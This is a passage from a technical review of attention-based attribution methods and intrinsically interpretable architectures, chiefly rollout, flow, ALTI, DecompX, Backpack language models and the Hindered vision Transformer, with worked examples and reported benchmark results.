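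A change to the architecture can remove most of the sink. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) multiply each head's output by a learned gate between 0 and 1, computed from the vector at the current position. A head can then contribute almost nothing by setting its gate near 0. In their models, the first token's average share of attention fell from nearly half to about 5%. This makes attention maps less cluttered but still not readable as token influence, because the values contain context from other tokens and a reader now has to multiply by the gate as well.

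Long inputs create a further difficulty because many sets of weights can give a head the same output. Suppose three tokens have projected values of 1, 2 and 3. Weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4 give an output of 2, and so do weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Brunner and colleagues prove that if a head attends over $n$ positions and its values have $d$ dimensions, the weights can move in at least $n - d - 1$ independent directions without changing their sum or the head's output. BERT's heads have 64 dimensions, so an input of 128 tokens leaves at least 63 such directions.

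"On Identifiability in Transformers" proposes subtracting the part of the attention weights that has no effect on the output, and calls what remains effective attention. Effective attention weights can be negative and don't have to sum to one. In BERT, they were identical to the raw weights for short inputs and diverged from them as inputs grew longer. The raw weights' peak on the separator token disappeared in the effective weights.

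Like the adversarial weights in the 2019 dispute, the proof does not show that a trained network would ever produce the alternatives. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to showing this. It studies transformers that process correctly nested brackets, a task simple enough to analyse fully. It proves that a single layer's attention pattern can be nearly random in a network that still solves the task, and finds that ordinary training produces very different solutions. An attention pattern that looks like bracket matching is therefore weak evidence that the network matches brackets that way.

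### Rollout and flow

If the mixing can be undone by calculation, no new architecture is needed. Post-hoc attribution leaves the trained model unchanged and calculates how much of its output to assign to each input token. The model therefore loses no accuracy and needs no retraining, and the result applies to the model people actually use rather than a more readable substitute.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed two such methods that need only the attention weights. Attention rollout multiplies the weights through the layers, as the opening example did by hand:

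1. In each layer, average the attention weights over the heads to get a matrix $W^{(l)}$, with a row for each receiving position and a column for each source.
2. Allow for the residual stream, which carries each position's old vector forward, by mixing in the identity matrix: $A^{(l)} = 0.5\,W^{(l)} + 0.5\,I$.
3. Multiply the matrices from the bottom up: $\tilde{A}^{(l)} = A^{(l)}\tilde{A}^{(l-1)}$, starting from $\tilde{A}^{(1)} = A^{(1)}$.
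4. Read off the row for the position that makes the prediction.

Each entry is then the sum over all routes from an input token to that position, where each route contributes the product of the weights along it.

Attention flow uses the same adjusted weights but treats them as the capacities of pipes. For each input token, it computes the most that can flow between that token and the output position. A route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, and routes that share a pipe must split its capacity.

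To compare them, suppose the proportions in the opening example are raw attention weights. In layer 1, position B gives 0.9 to A and 0.1 to itself, and the other two positions attend only to themselves. The methods give these scores for position C after layer 2:

| | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-2 attention weight | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| Rollout | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.55 |
| Flow | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.55 |

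Both methods move credit from B to A, but neither comes near 0.82 and 0.08, because the residual adjustment assigns at least half of every position to its own previous content. If attention had filled position B with 0.9 of token A, rollout could not represent it. The true proportion depends on the lengths of the vectors, which differ between layers and positions, but rollout always uses one half. It also assumes that the value matrices and feed-forward networks leave the proportions unchanged, and averaging the heads treats them as equally important.

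Abnar and Zuidema tested the methods on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the answer depends on "key". To measure each token's total influence, they replaced the tokens one at a time with an "unknown" marker and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer. They then compared the resulting ranking with each method's scores. The table gives the average rank correlation over 2,000 sentences, with scores calculated up to each layer.

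| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw weights | 0.69 | 0.10 | −0.11 | −0.09 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Rollout | 0.32 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| Flow | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

In the last layer, both methods do far better than the raw weights. But the raw weights of layer 1, where each position still holds a single token, score 0.69. On this task, rollout through six layers was almost no better than reading the first layer alone.

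The results were much weaker for the pretrained model DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, when it judged the sentiment of film reviews. Abnar and Zuidema compared its last-layer scores with input gradients on 100 examples and found correlations of 0.09 for raw weights, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. They advise caution because of the many simplifying assumptions. They also say that rollout and flow need a correction in models that generate text from left to right, because early tokens are visible to more positions.

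*Attention Flows for General Transformers* (Metzger, Siber and colleagues, 2022) rescales each token's flow score so that, if all attention weights were equal, the score would not depend on the token's position. The paper also shows that tokens in the same layer compete for capacity, which contradicts an assumption behind an earlier claim that flow values are Shapley values. A Shapley value is a fair share from game theory: the amount a player adds to a team's payoff, averaged over every order in which the players could join. Tokens A and B compete in this way in the example above. Their flows are 0.45 and 0.40, but together they can send only 0.45, because most of both flows has to pass through one pipe with a capacity of 0.4.

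Metzger and colleagues restore the result by calculating a separate flow for each token and defining a team's payoff as the sum of its members' flows. Each token's flow is then its Shapley value by definition. They call this correspondence trivial, and it gives no further reason to think the flow matches what the model did.

### Following vectors instead of weights

Rollout's most obvious weakness is that it ignores the vectors that the weights multiply. Kobayashi and colleagues include them in their norm-based analysis, which replaces the weight $\alpha_{ij}$ with the length of the weighted vector, $\|\alpha_{ij}u_j\|$. They tested it on BERT and on German-to-English translation models. For the translation models, they could check the results against sentence pairs in which people had marked which German word corresponds to each English one. Picking the source word with the longest weighted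 vector recovered these pairs more accurately than picking the one with the largest weight. Heads in earlier layers focused on the source word matching the English word just read, and heads in later layers focused on the one matching the English word the model was about to output.

However, a vector's length does not capture its direction, so two long vectors that cancel each other would both look important. The analysis also covers one layer at a time, so it still assigns content to positions.

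Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, address both problems with a method called ALTI. It takes the output $y_i$ of a whole attention block, including the residual stream and normalisation, and writes it as a sum of one vector $t_{ij}$ per source position. It scores each source by how close its vector comes to the total,

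$$c_{ij} \propto \max\big(0,\ \|y_i\|_1 - \|y_i - t_{ij}\|_1\big),$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of the entries. ALTI rescales the scores to sum to one and multiplies the layers together as rollout does. The share of the residual stream is now a measurement instead of a fixed half.

For the two-source head from the first section, whose weighted vectors were (0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the formula gives 22% and 78%, close to the projection measure's 24% and 76%. If the first vector is (−0.4, 0), its ALTI score is zero, whereas the projection measure gave −12%, so ALTI doesn't show that this source worked against the output. Ferrando and colleagues report that ALTI's explanations were more faithful than those of gradient methods. ALTI still leaves out the feed-forward networks, and multiplying the layers' contribution matrices assumes that a vector's content is passed on in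 fixed proportions, although the next head may use only part of it.

Instead of proportions, DecompX (Modarressi, Fayyaz et al., 2023) keeps a separate vector for each input token at every position, and carries these vectors through every layer to the classifier. Attention is easy to handle because, with its weights held fixed, it only adds vectors and multiplies them by matrices. For a non-linear function $f$ in the feed-forward network, DecompX multiplies each token's part of the actual input $z$ by the slope $f(z)/z$, so the parts add up to the true output. Each token ends up with a positive or negative contribution to the score of the predicted class.

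Modarressi and colleagues tested DecompX's ranking by masking tokens and measuring how the prediction changed. DecompX did better than earlier gradient and vector methods on several datasets. It is probably the strongest form of the approach for BERT-like classifiers, because it includes every component and needs no rule for combining layers.

But the slope rule is only one possible way to divide an activation function's output among tokens. In the earlier ReLU example, with contributions of 2 and −3, the slope is zero, so both tokens get zero credit. This correctly divides the output of zero, but it misses that the second token switched the unit off. Without that token, the output would have been 2. DecompX treats activation functions much as the frozen-weights method treats attention, counting what each token contributes through them but not how the token affects how much gets through.

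### An exact linear map for a single input

*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) extends this idea to current language models, including Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, with up to 14 billion parameters. Many of their components have the form $A(x)\,x$, the input $x$ multiplied by a matrix that depends on $x$. The activation function Swish, for example, is $x$ times a sigmoid of $x$. Attention is a set of weights times a linear function of $x$, and normalisation is $x$ divided by a measure of its size.

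Golden runs the model on a given text and freezes every factor $A(x)$ at the value it took. The rest is linear, so the final vector $y$ from which the model predicts the next token is exactly a sum with one term per input token:

$$y = \sum_i J_i\, e_i.$$

Here the matrix $J_i$ is the derivative of the partly frozen model with respect to the embedding $e_i$. In double-precision arithmetic, the sum matched the model's actual output with a relative error below 10⁻¹³. Ordinary derivatives, with nothing frozen, did not reproduce the output at all.

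The method requires a model whose components have no added constants, as is the case for many open models. The calculation must also be repeated for each text. For Llama 3.2 3B, every $J_i$ is a 3,072 by 3,072 matrix, and an eight-token input took about 10 seconds. A faster version that calculates only the strongest directions of each matrix handled more than 400 tokens, but its reconstruction is no longer exact.

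As a further check, Golden blended the matrix that an intermediate layer produced for "The Golden Gate" into the processing of other prompts. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. These are pilot results, but they suggest that the matrices capture some of the model's meaning as well as its arithmetic.

An unmodified 14-billion-parameter model's output can be written as an exact sum over input tokens, but there is more than one way to divide it, so exactness alone does not make special architectures unnecessary. Llama's feed-forward networks multiply two quantities, a gate $g$ and a signal $s$, both computed from the same vector. Suppose $g$ came entirely from token A and $s$ entirely from token B. The product would be zero if either token's contribution were zero, but Golden freezes the gate, which gives B all the credit. Freezing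 the signal and the sigmoid inside the gate instead would give A all the credit and reproduce the output equally well.

The reconstruction error therefore cannot show which division is right. The matrices also do not predict what would happen if a token changed, because the frozen factors would change too. Golden says the map holds only at the exact input and would be extremely different even a short distance away. The map fully accounts for content influence under one rule for what to freeze, but the model's weight-setting influence is included in the matrices and not shown separately.

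### Learning to read the weights

Another approach is to train a second network to turn attention weights into importance scores. Cohen-Wang and colleagues used a simple version of this when they fitted coefficients to removal experiments. *Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) instead trains a network, ExpNet, to predict which words people highlight as the reason for a label.

ExpNet works on BERT classifiers, which predict from the final vector at [CLS], a special token at the start of the text. For each word, it takes the attention weights from [CLS] to the word and from the word to [CLS] in each of the 12 heads of BERT's last layer, giving 24 numbers. A hidden layer of 16 units turns these into a probability that the word is important. Mihaila used three tasks (film-review sentiment in SST-2, grammatical errors in CoLA and hate speech in HateXplain), and always trained ExpNet on two and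 tested it on the third. For SST-2 and CoLA, the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet marked the important words in the training data, and people marked them in the test sets.

The table gives F1 scores for agreement with the human highlights.

| Method | SST-2 | CoLA | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |
| Raw last-layer attention | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| Attention rollout | 0.133 | 0.347 | 0.356 |
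| Best of twelve existing methods | 0.350 | 0.356 | 0.396 |
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |
| ExpNet, word-to-[CLS] weights only | 0.269 | 0.384 | 0.503 |

ExpNet beat all twelve existing methods on every task without being trained on that task, and it needs only one pass through a tiny network. Mihaila reports a 31% improvement over the best existing method on CoLA, but random choice also beat all twelve there, and ExpNet's improvement over random choice is 21%.

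These scores measure plausibility. Mihaila defends that choice by arguing that faithfulness tests are also flawed, since deleting words produces unnatural text and a network can compensate for what is missing. Both objections are reasonable. But a method trained to match human highlights will tend to produce such highlights even when the classifier relied on something else, which is when an explanation would be most useful.

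On HateXplain (the last row of the table), ExpNet best matched human judgement when it used only the weights from each word to [CLS]. Mihaila suggests that offensive words directly influence the classification there. In the last layer, though, the word-to-[CLS] weights affect only the vector at the word's own position, and the classifier reads only the vector at [CLS], so these weights could not have affected the prediction.

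## Backpack language models, which sum fixed word vectors

*Backpack Language Models* (Hewitt, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) introduces a model that predicts the next word from a weighted sum of fixed vectors, each belonging to a single word. A full transformer computes only the weights, and the scores for the next word are a linear function of the sum. The transformer's layers therefore never mix the content of these vectors, whereas methods that analyse a finished transformer have to divide up content that its layers have already mixed.

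### Sense vectors and the weighted sum

Every token in a Backpack's vocabulary has $k$ vectors of its own, called sense vectors. Hewitt and colleagues mostly used $k = 16$. A prediction takes five steps:

1. A small feed-forward network converts each token's embedding into its $k$ sense vectors. The embedding is its only input, so a word has the same sense vectors at every position in every text.
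2. A transformer processes the text so far and produces a vector at each position, which mixes information from many tokens as usual.
3. Queries and keys come from these mixed vectors and give a separate set of softmax weights for each sense.
4. The model multiplies every sense vector by its weight and adds up the results.
5. The dot product of this sum with a token's embedding is that token's score.

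Write $c_\ell(x_j)$ for sense $\ell$ of the token at position $j$, $\alpha_{\ell ij}$ for the weight it gets at position $i$, and $e_w$ for the embedding of a candidate next token $w$. Steps 4 and 5 are then

$$o_i = \sum_{j \le i}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k} \alpha_{\ell ij}\, c_\ell(x_j), \qquad z_i(w) = e_w \cdot o_i.$$

The weights are non-negative, and for each sense they sum to one over the positions. The weighted sum does not include the mixed vectors from step 2.

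The feed-forward network in step 1 reduces the number of parameters. Learning 16 separate vectors of 768 numbers for each of 50,257 tokens would take about 618 million parameters, while the largest model in the 2023 experiments needed only 46 million for its sense vectors. After training, the sense vectors can be stored in a lookup table.

Some older designs are special cases of the Backpack. One version of word2vec, a 2013 method for learning word vectors, predicts a missing word from the average of its neighbours' vectors, which makes it a Backpack with one sense per word and equal weights. The single attention layer that Elhage and colleagues analysed is also a Backpack, with each head's projected values as the sense vectors. It computes its queries and keys directly from the embeddings, which limits how well its weights can reflect context. The Backpack language model computes its weights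 with a deep network but still sums fixed vectors for each word, as the one-layer model does.

### What one sense adds to one score

Putting the sum into the formula for the score gives

$$z_i(w) = \sum_{j \le i}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k} \alpha_{\ell ij}\, g_\ell(x_j, w), \qquad g_\ell(x_j, w) = e_w \cdot c_\ell(x_j).$$

Sense $\ell$ of the token at position $j$ therefore contributes exactly $\alpha_{\ell ij}\, g_\ell(x_j, w)$ to the score of $w$, where $g_\ell(x_j, w)$ depends only on the source token and the candidate. Sun and Hewitt (2023), in *Character-level Chinese Backpack Language Models*, describe these fixed scores as the meaning of a sense, and the weight as its importance in the context. A sense counts against a candidate when its fixed score is negative. Context cannot turn a sense that favours a candidate into one that opposes it, because the weights are never negative.

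The final softmax turns scores into probabilities, which do not split up this way because every probability depends on all the scores. The ratio of two probabilities does split, because the softmax's denominator cancels:

$$\log\frac{p(w)}{p(w')} = \sum_{j \le i}\sum_{\ell=1}^{k} \alpha_{\ell ij}\,\big(g_\ell(x_j, w) - g_\ell(x_j, w')\big).$$

Suppose a Backpack with two senses per word is predicting whether "she" or "he" comes after "nurse said". The weights and fixed scores below are invented.

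| Source | Weight | Fixed score, "she" | Fixed score, "he" | Contribution to "she" | Contribution to "he" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nurse, sense 1 | 0.7 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| nurse, sense 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| said, sense 1 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| said, sense 2 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| Total | | | | 3.5 | 2.4 |

The scores differ by 1.1, so "she" is about three times as likely as "he" ($e^{1.1} \approx 3.0$). Sense 1 of "nurse" accounts for 1.4 of the difference and sense 2 of "said" for −0.3. The weights alone would not show this, because sense 2 of "said" has nearly as much weight as sense 1 of "nurse" but favours "he". Weights in any attention head have this limitation, but in a Backpack you can always multiply them by the fixed scores.

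Skianis, Meladianos and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Backpack Language Models*, found that the contributions in the model released by Hewitt and colleagues add up to its actual scores, with a relative error of about 4 in 10 million. They also trained a 70M-parameter Backpack of the original kind and, at 300 positions, removed the ten largest contributions one at a time. Each removal changed the score by the amount the formula gives. This result was guaranteed, because removing a term from a sum while the other weights stay fixed subtracts only that term.

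Removing the top ten terms together cut the probability of the target token by a factor of about 33, while removing ten random terms changed almost nothing. Keeping only the top ten cut it by a factor of about 4. A short list of terms therefore often accounts for most of a prediction, even though a late position can have more than 8,000 terms in texts of up to 512 tokens with 16 senses each.

### How well Backpacks predict text

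Hewitt and colleagues trained Backpacks of three sizes, each on about 52 billion tokens from OpenWebText, a public collection of English web pages. They compared each Backpack with an ordinary transformer the same size as the one inside it. Their main measure was perplexity, the exponential of the validation loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage from distant context, and BLiMP tests whether it assigns higher probability to grammatical sentences than to ungrammatical ones.

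| Model (2023) | Parameters | OpenWebText perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy | BLiMP accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpack, Micro | 40M | 31.5 | 24.7% | 75.6% |
| Transformer, Micro | 30M | 34.4 | 21.3% | 77.8% |
| Backpack, Mini | 100M | 23.5 | 31.6% | 76.2% |
| Transformer, Mini | 70M | 24.5 | 29.7% | 80.4% |
| Backpack, Small | 170M | 20.1 | 37.5% | 76.3% |
| Transformer, Small | 124M | 20.2 | 34.9% | 81.9% |

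The Backpack's lead over the transformer in perplexity shrank from 2.9 points at the smallest size to 0.1 at the largest. At the largest size, it did better on LAMBADA but 5.6 points worse on BLiMP, which tests grammar. Its BLiMP score barely improved with size, while the transformer's rose by four points. Hewitt and colleagues report this weakness without explaining it. The Backpack took about 1.4 times as long to run as its inner transformer alone.

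This comparison allows the Backpack extra parameters for its sense vectors. Skianis and colleagues compared models of equal total size and found that the Backpack did clearly worse. With about 70M parameters on Wikipedia text, it reached a perplexity of 24.60, against 21.09 for a transformer. With about 350M parameters on OpenWebText, the figures were 20.48 and 18.02. The transformers had more layers because the Backpacks used some of their parameters for sense vectors. But the smaller Backpack also did worse than a transformer with the same number of layers as the Backpack's inner transformer, which reached 23.38. Shorter training may explain part of the gap, since Skianis and colleagues trained these models on about 1.3 billion tokens, and Hewitt and colleagues had found that Backpacks take longer to converge.

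The number of senses matters a great deal. In a shorter set of runs with the Mini size, Hewitt and colleagues got these perplexities:

| Senses per word | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 38.6 | 29.3 | 26.0 | 24.1 |

Giving each word several senses lets the weights blend different patterns of effects on the next word. With only one sense, a word would have a single pattern, which context could only make stronger or weaker. "Interest", for example, would have to favour "rate" and "groups" in the same proportion whether the text was about banks or lobbyists.

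### What the senses contain

To interpret a sense vector, Hewitt and colleagues list the tokens to which it gives the highest fixed scores. Some senses have similar roles across many words. Sense 12 favours related words, such as "quick" and "fast" for "quickly". Sense 3 favours likely continuations, such as "cutter" for "pizza" and "rate" for "interest". Sense 14 favours objects of verbs, such as "bridges" for "build". The shared feed-forward network that produces the senses may explain this consistency.

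These senses differ from dictionary senses. Hewitt and colleagues describe them as aspects of how a word helps to predict others. They warn that a list of top words shows only a small part of what a sense does, since each sense scores every token in the vocabulary. Some senses have no recognisable theme, so a reader can't put their contributions into words, even though the contributions are still exact.

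The senses hold a good deal of lexical information. On SimLex-999, which compares a model's similarity scores for word pairs with human ratings, sense 12 had a rank correlation of 0.522. The word embeddings of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter transformer, had a correlation of 0.492.

### Changing what a word contributes

Context can only scale a word's sense vectors, so editing one has the same kind of effect everywhere the word appears. Hewitt and colleagues tried such edits in three ways.

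*Backpack Language Models* reports that sense 10 of many profession nouns encodes a gender stereotype. For "nurse" it lowers the scores of "he" and "himself", and for "developer" it lowers those of "she" and "herself". The paper measured this bias with 40 profession nouns and 13 prompts, such as "My CEO said that", by calculating how many times more likely the favoured pronoun was than the other, so an unbiased model would score 1. The Backpack's average ratio was 4.34, and removing sense 10 from the profession noun reduced it to 2.88. Choosing how much of the sense to keep for each noun, using separate prompts, reduced it to 2.16.

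Reducing a sense can work better than removing it. For example, removing sense 1 of "nurse" would leave scores of 1.4 for "she" and 1.7 for "he", so the bias would reverse. Keeping about 21% of the sense would make the pronouns equally likely.

For comparison, Hewitt and colleagues removed a gender direction from the profession nouns' embeddings in the ordinary transformer, and its ratio fell only from 7.02 to 6.72. The Backpack was less biased to begin with, which they could not explain. The test was also narrow, since each prompt contained a single profession. Skianis and colleagues later found that the approach still works in larger models. They used the fixed scores to find the most gendered sense of each of 20 nouns and removed that sense. In a 350M-parameter Backpack of the original kind, the average gap between the log-probabilities of "he" and "she" fell from 1.29 to 0.96.

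*Topic control.* To steer generated text towards a topic such as sports, Hewitt and colleagues ranked all sense vectors in the vocabulary by how strongly each favours the topic's label words, then multiplied the weights of the highest-ranked senses. The strongest setting multiplied the weights of the top fifth by 3.3 and those of the next fifth by 3. The factors moved back towards 1 once the text had taken up the topic.

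"Backpack Language Models" compares topic control in a Backpack with PPLM, a slower method that steers an ordinary transformer with gradients, on 17 topics. At the middle control strength, a classifier recognised the intended topic in 24.3% of the Backpack's texts, up from 7.4% without control. These texts scored 0.90 on MAUVE, which measures how closely generated text resembles human text and has a maximum of 1. At a similar success rate of 23.9%, PPLM scored 0.81. PPLM's highest success rate was 40.8%, against the Backpack's 35.3%, but its MAUVE score at that rate was only 0.25. The Backpack sometimes produced poor text too. For example, its first successful sample for the fashion topic mostly repeats the word "fashion".

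Hewitt and colleagues also changed which company the model associates with the MacBook. In each sense vector of "MacBook", they replaced the part that pointed towards the embedding of "Apple" with a matching amount of "HP". Senses unrelated to Apple hardly changed. The edited model then continued a prompt about the MacBook's form factor with a remark about HP and "its Linux-based computing strategy". A similar edit moved the quarterback Tom Brady from the Patriots to the Colts. Hewitt and colleagues showed only a few samples and gave no success rate. *Model Editing with Canonical Examples* (2024) develops the idea into sense finetuning, a method that automatically chooses what to change.

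### The network that sets the weights

The hard part of a Backpack's computation, setting the weights, is still opaque. In the 170M-parameter Backpack, the transformer that computes the weights has 124M of the parameters and is difficult to read for the same reasons as an ordinary transformer. The contributions in the table for "nurse said" leave out the tokens' influence on the weights, so they do not explain why sense 1 of "nurse" had a weight of 0.7.

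In the worst case, the transformer could compute the next word by itself and use the sense vectors only to encode the result. Hewitt and colleagues point out that a sufficiently complex network could use the sense vectors as arbitrary building blocks if enough of them were independent. With 16 senses per word and 768 dimensions, 48 different words could supply enough vectors, although non-negative weights with fixed sums would still limit the combinations. The contributions would still add up correctly, but the largest might come from words whose vectors happened to be useful for the encoding, rather than words that led to the prediction. The bias experiment is some evidence against this worst case, since removing a sense with a recognisable meaning had the effect that its meaning suggested, but it doesn't show that all senses work this way.

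Hewitt and colleagues agree that Backpacks are not inherently interpretable, though they add that "we believe no architecture is." In their view, an architecture provides tools, and a Backpack adds a guarantee about how its sense vectors enter the prediction. Its usefulness depends on how well the learned senses have specialised for a particular purpose. That is a reasonable defence of the model as something to edit, but the guarantee covers only half of the computation, so it only partly explains why the model made a prediction.

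Another objection is that adding fixed vectors cannot express how words modify one another. In "the film was not good", "not" reverses what "good" implies, and it isn't obvious how a sum could represent that. Hewitt and colleagues reply that the weights can do this, provided that the words in the text supply the necessary vectors. The transformer could detect the negation and move weight from a sense of "good" that favours praise to senses that favour criticism. They don't test negation separately, and they say they don't know whether Backpacks are as expressive as transformers. If their account is right, the list of contributions for such a sentence would show that "good" added little praise, but it wouldn't show that "not" was the cause.

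*Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, raises the more general objection that adding fixed senses may be too limited when their meanings interact non-linearly. To measure part of this effect, Skianis and colleagues put a non-linear network between the sum and the scores. Perplexity improved only from 24.60 to 23.97, which is 18% of the gap to the transformer of equal size. The change also removed exact attribution, and the typical error in a contribution was 48%. The linear output therefore accounts for little of the gap, and most of it comes chiefly from losing the layers that the sense vectors displace.

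Non-negative weights turned out to be a further restriction. When "bank" appears in a text about finance, an ordinary Backpack can ignore the sense related to rivers but can't subtract it. Skianis and colleagues compute two sets of softmax weights for each sense and subtract one from the other:

$$\alpha_{\ell ij} = \alpha^{(1)}_{\ell ij} - \lambda_\ell\, \alpha^{(2)}_{\ell ij},$$

where the model learns $\lambda_\ell$ for each sense. The contribution formula does not change. In their example, a financial context moved the weight of the river sense from −0.10 to −0.50, whereas in the original design it only moved from 0.07 to 0.06. Perplexity fell from 24.60 to 23.52 in the 70M-parameter model and from 20.48 to 19.96 in the 350M-parameter one. The improvement required about 16% and 12% lower training speed respectively.

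Signed weights can be negative and sum to $1 - \lambda_\ell$, so they are no longer shares of attention. They evidently do more than choose among a word's meanings, the role the "bank" example suggests. Setting the trained 70M model's negative weights to zero and rescaling the others raised its perplexity from 23.5 to 350. If subtraction mainly cancelled wrong meanings, the damage should have been greatest after words with many dictionary senses, but it was slightly smaller after those words and largest after punctuation and word fragments.

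### Chinese characters

A sense vector is hard to interpret when its token is only a fragment of a word. This happens in English, but it is a bigger problem in Chinese text with one token per character, because most Chinese words combine several characters. Sun and Hewitt trained Backpacks on Chinese text tokenized this way. Their 134M-parameter Backpack had a perplexity of 9.18, slightly worse than the 8.87 of a 104M-parameter transformer. At a smaller size, the Backpack was slightly better, with 16.25 against 16.66.

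They expected that a word whose meaning does not follow from its characters would need those characters in stable proportions, and they roughly found this. Across contexts, each character's share of the word's total weight changed by no more than 20% in about 96% of cases for compound words, 90% for loanwords and 99% for idioms.

Bias edits also worked on characters. In the word for "soldier" (士兵), removing sense 15 from the second character, 兵 ("arms"), cut the word's bias ratio from 58 to 21. In the transformer, projecting out a gender direction cut the ratio from 70 to 56. But removing the sense from both characters of a word was less effective than removing it from one, and Sun and Hewitt found no single sense that worked for all professions. Characters in loanwords often stand only for sounds, so they have no meaningful senses to edit.

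The Backpack was also less stable to train than the transformer. Sun and Hewitt attribute this to the lack of normalisation on the weighted sum, which let poor batches of data cause sudden large changes in the sense vectors. Normalising the sum would help, but the scores would no longer be linear in the sense vectors, so the contributions would not be exact.

### Larger Backpacks and converted transformers

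The largest Backpacks in the later work are still small by current standards. Cruz, Adelani and Aji (2026), in *Multilinguality as Sense Adaptation*, trained English Backpacks around transformers of 345M and 762M parameters, then adapted them to other languages. Larger models did better, with perplexity on Indonesian falling from 10.58 for the smallest Backpack to 8.18 for the largest. The comparison is only among Backpacks, so it does not show whether the gap to ordinary transformers widens with size. Cruz and colleagues left models with billions of parameters to future work.

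Converting an existing transformer would avoid training a large Backpack from scratch, but attempts so far have failed. Cruz and Aji (2026), in *Sense Representations Are Inducible Interfaces*, tried several ways of converting SmolLM2-360M, a small open language model. The sense vectors became distinct from one another, but the model's perplexity rose from 25.1 to between 196 and 357.

Cruz and Aji think a sum of senses is too limited to represent what the original model computes. The 32 strongest directions in that model's final vectors account for only 84.9% of their variance, and reaching 95% takes 287 directions. They acknowledge that this does not prove conversion impossible. Comparing with 32 directions may also be too strict, because a Backpack sums senses from every earlier word, not just 32 vectors.

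Their alternative, ACROS, keeps the original model frozen and adds a sum of sense vectors beside it. If $b_i$ is the frozen model's final vector, $m_i$ the weighted sum of senses and $\gamma$ a learned number that starts at zero, the scores come from

$$h_i = b_i + \gamma\, m_i.$$

Perplexity stays at 25.09, and changing the senses shifts predictions in sensible ways. But only the $\gamma\, m_i$ part of each score can now be attributed exactly to single words. The rest comes from $b_i$, where the tokens are as mixed as in any other transformer.

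## The Hindered Transformer, which keeps image patches apart

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches, turns each patch into a vector, and adds one extra vector, the classification token, which doesn't represent any patch. Attention and feed-forward layers update all these vectors. After the last layer, a linear classifier uses only the classification token to score each class, such as "gull" or "crow".

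Vision transformers mix information between patches, just as language models mix it between words, so the vector at a patch may have little to do with what that part of the image shows. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) reports an extreme case in ViT-B/16, a standard vision transformer. The patches that scored as most closely tied to the classification token were mostly background. Masking the highest-scoring patches did not reduce accuracy, even when the mask covered 70% of them, whereas masking the same number of low-scoring patches cut accuracy by up to 60%. A heatmap of those scores would therefore have highlighted the patches that mattered least to accuracy. The paper suggests that information about the object had spread into the background during training.

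*The Explainability Illusion* (2026) identifies another problem in most vision transformer classifiers. The classifier does not use the patch vectors of the last layer, so training does not require them to represent anything useful about their own patch.

*Disentangling Visual Transformers* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2025) introduces the Hindered Transformer (HiT), which prevents information from mixing between image patches. A patch's vector can change from layer to layer, but the changes depend only on that patch. Like a Backpack, HiT predicts from a weighted sum of vectors that each belong to one source. A Backpack sets its weights with a full transformer, which HiT doesn't have.

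### Restricting the updates

Every attention layer computes a sum over sources. If each source holds information from only one patch, each term in the sum is the contribution of a single patch. Jeanneret and colleagues change the standard layer so that each source holds information from only one patch at every depth.

The first change lets only the classification token attend, so attention doesn't update the patches. They go straight to the feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. A patch's vector therefore depends only on its own pixels and its position in the image.

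This is not enough, because the feed-forward network would still process the classification token after it had collected content from many patches. A non-linear function of that mixture has no unique division among the patches. So the classification token also skips the feed-forward network, and it no longer counts as one of the sources it attends to. Write $c_l$ for the classification token entering layer $l$, $x_{l,j}$ for the vector of patch $j$, and $X_l$ for all the patch vectors together. The updates are then

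$$c_{l+1} = c_l + \mathrm{Attention}(c_l, X_l), \qquad x_{l+1,j} = x_{l,j} + \mathrm{FFN}(x_{l,j}),$$

where the query comes from $c_l$ and the keys and values come from $X_l$.

The larger version, HiT-B, has the same 12 layers, 12 heads and 768-number vectors as the standard ViT-B. It omits the last feed-forward network because the model doesn't use the patches after the final attention step. HiT-B has 81.8 million parameters, compared with 86.9 million for ViT-B.

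### Each patch's share of a class score

The classification token only ever has things added to it. Its final value is therefore its starting value plus everything that attention has added:

$$c_L = c_0 + \sum_{l=0}^{L-1}\Big(b_l + \sum_j \sum_h \alpha^{(l,h)}_j\, u^{(l,h)}_j\Big).$$

Here $\alpha^{(l,h)}_j$ is the weight that head $h$ of layer $l$ gives to patch $j$, $u^{(l,h)}_j$ is the patch's projected value, and $b_l$ is a constant that the attention layer adds. The starting vector $c_0$ is the same for every image.

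The classifier has a vector $w_k$ for each class $k$, and the class score is $w_k \cdot c_L$, apart from any constant of the classifier's own. Because this is linear, patch $j$ contributes

$$a_j(k) = \sum_l \sum_h \alpha^{(l,h)}_j\, \big(w_k \cdot u^{(l,h)}_j\big).$$

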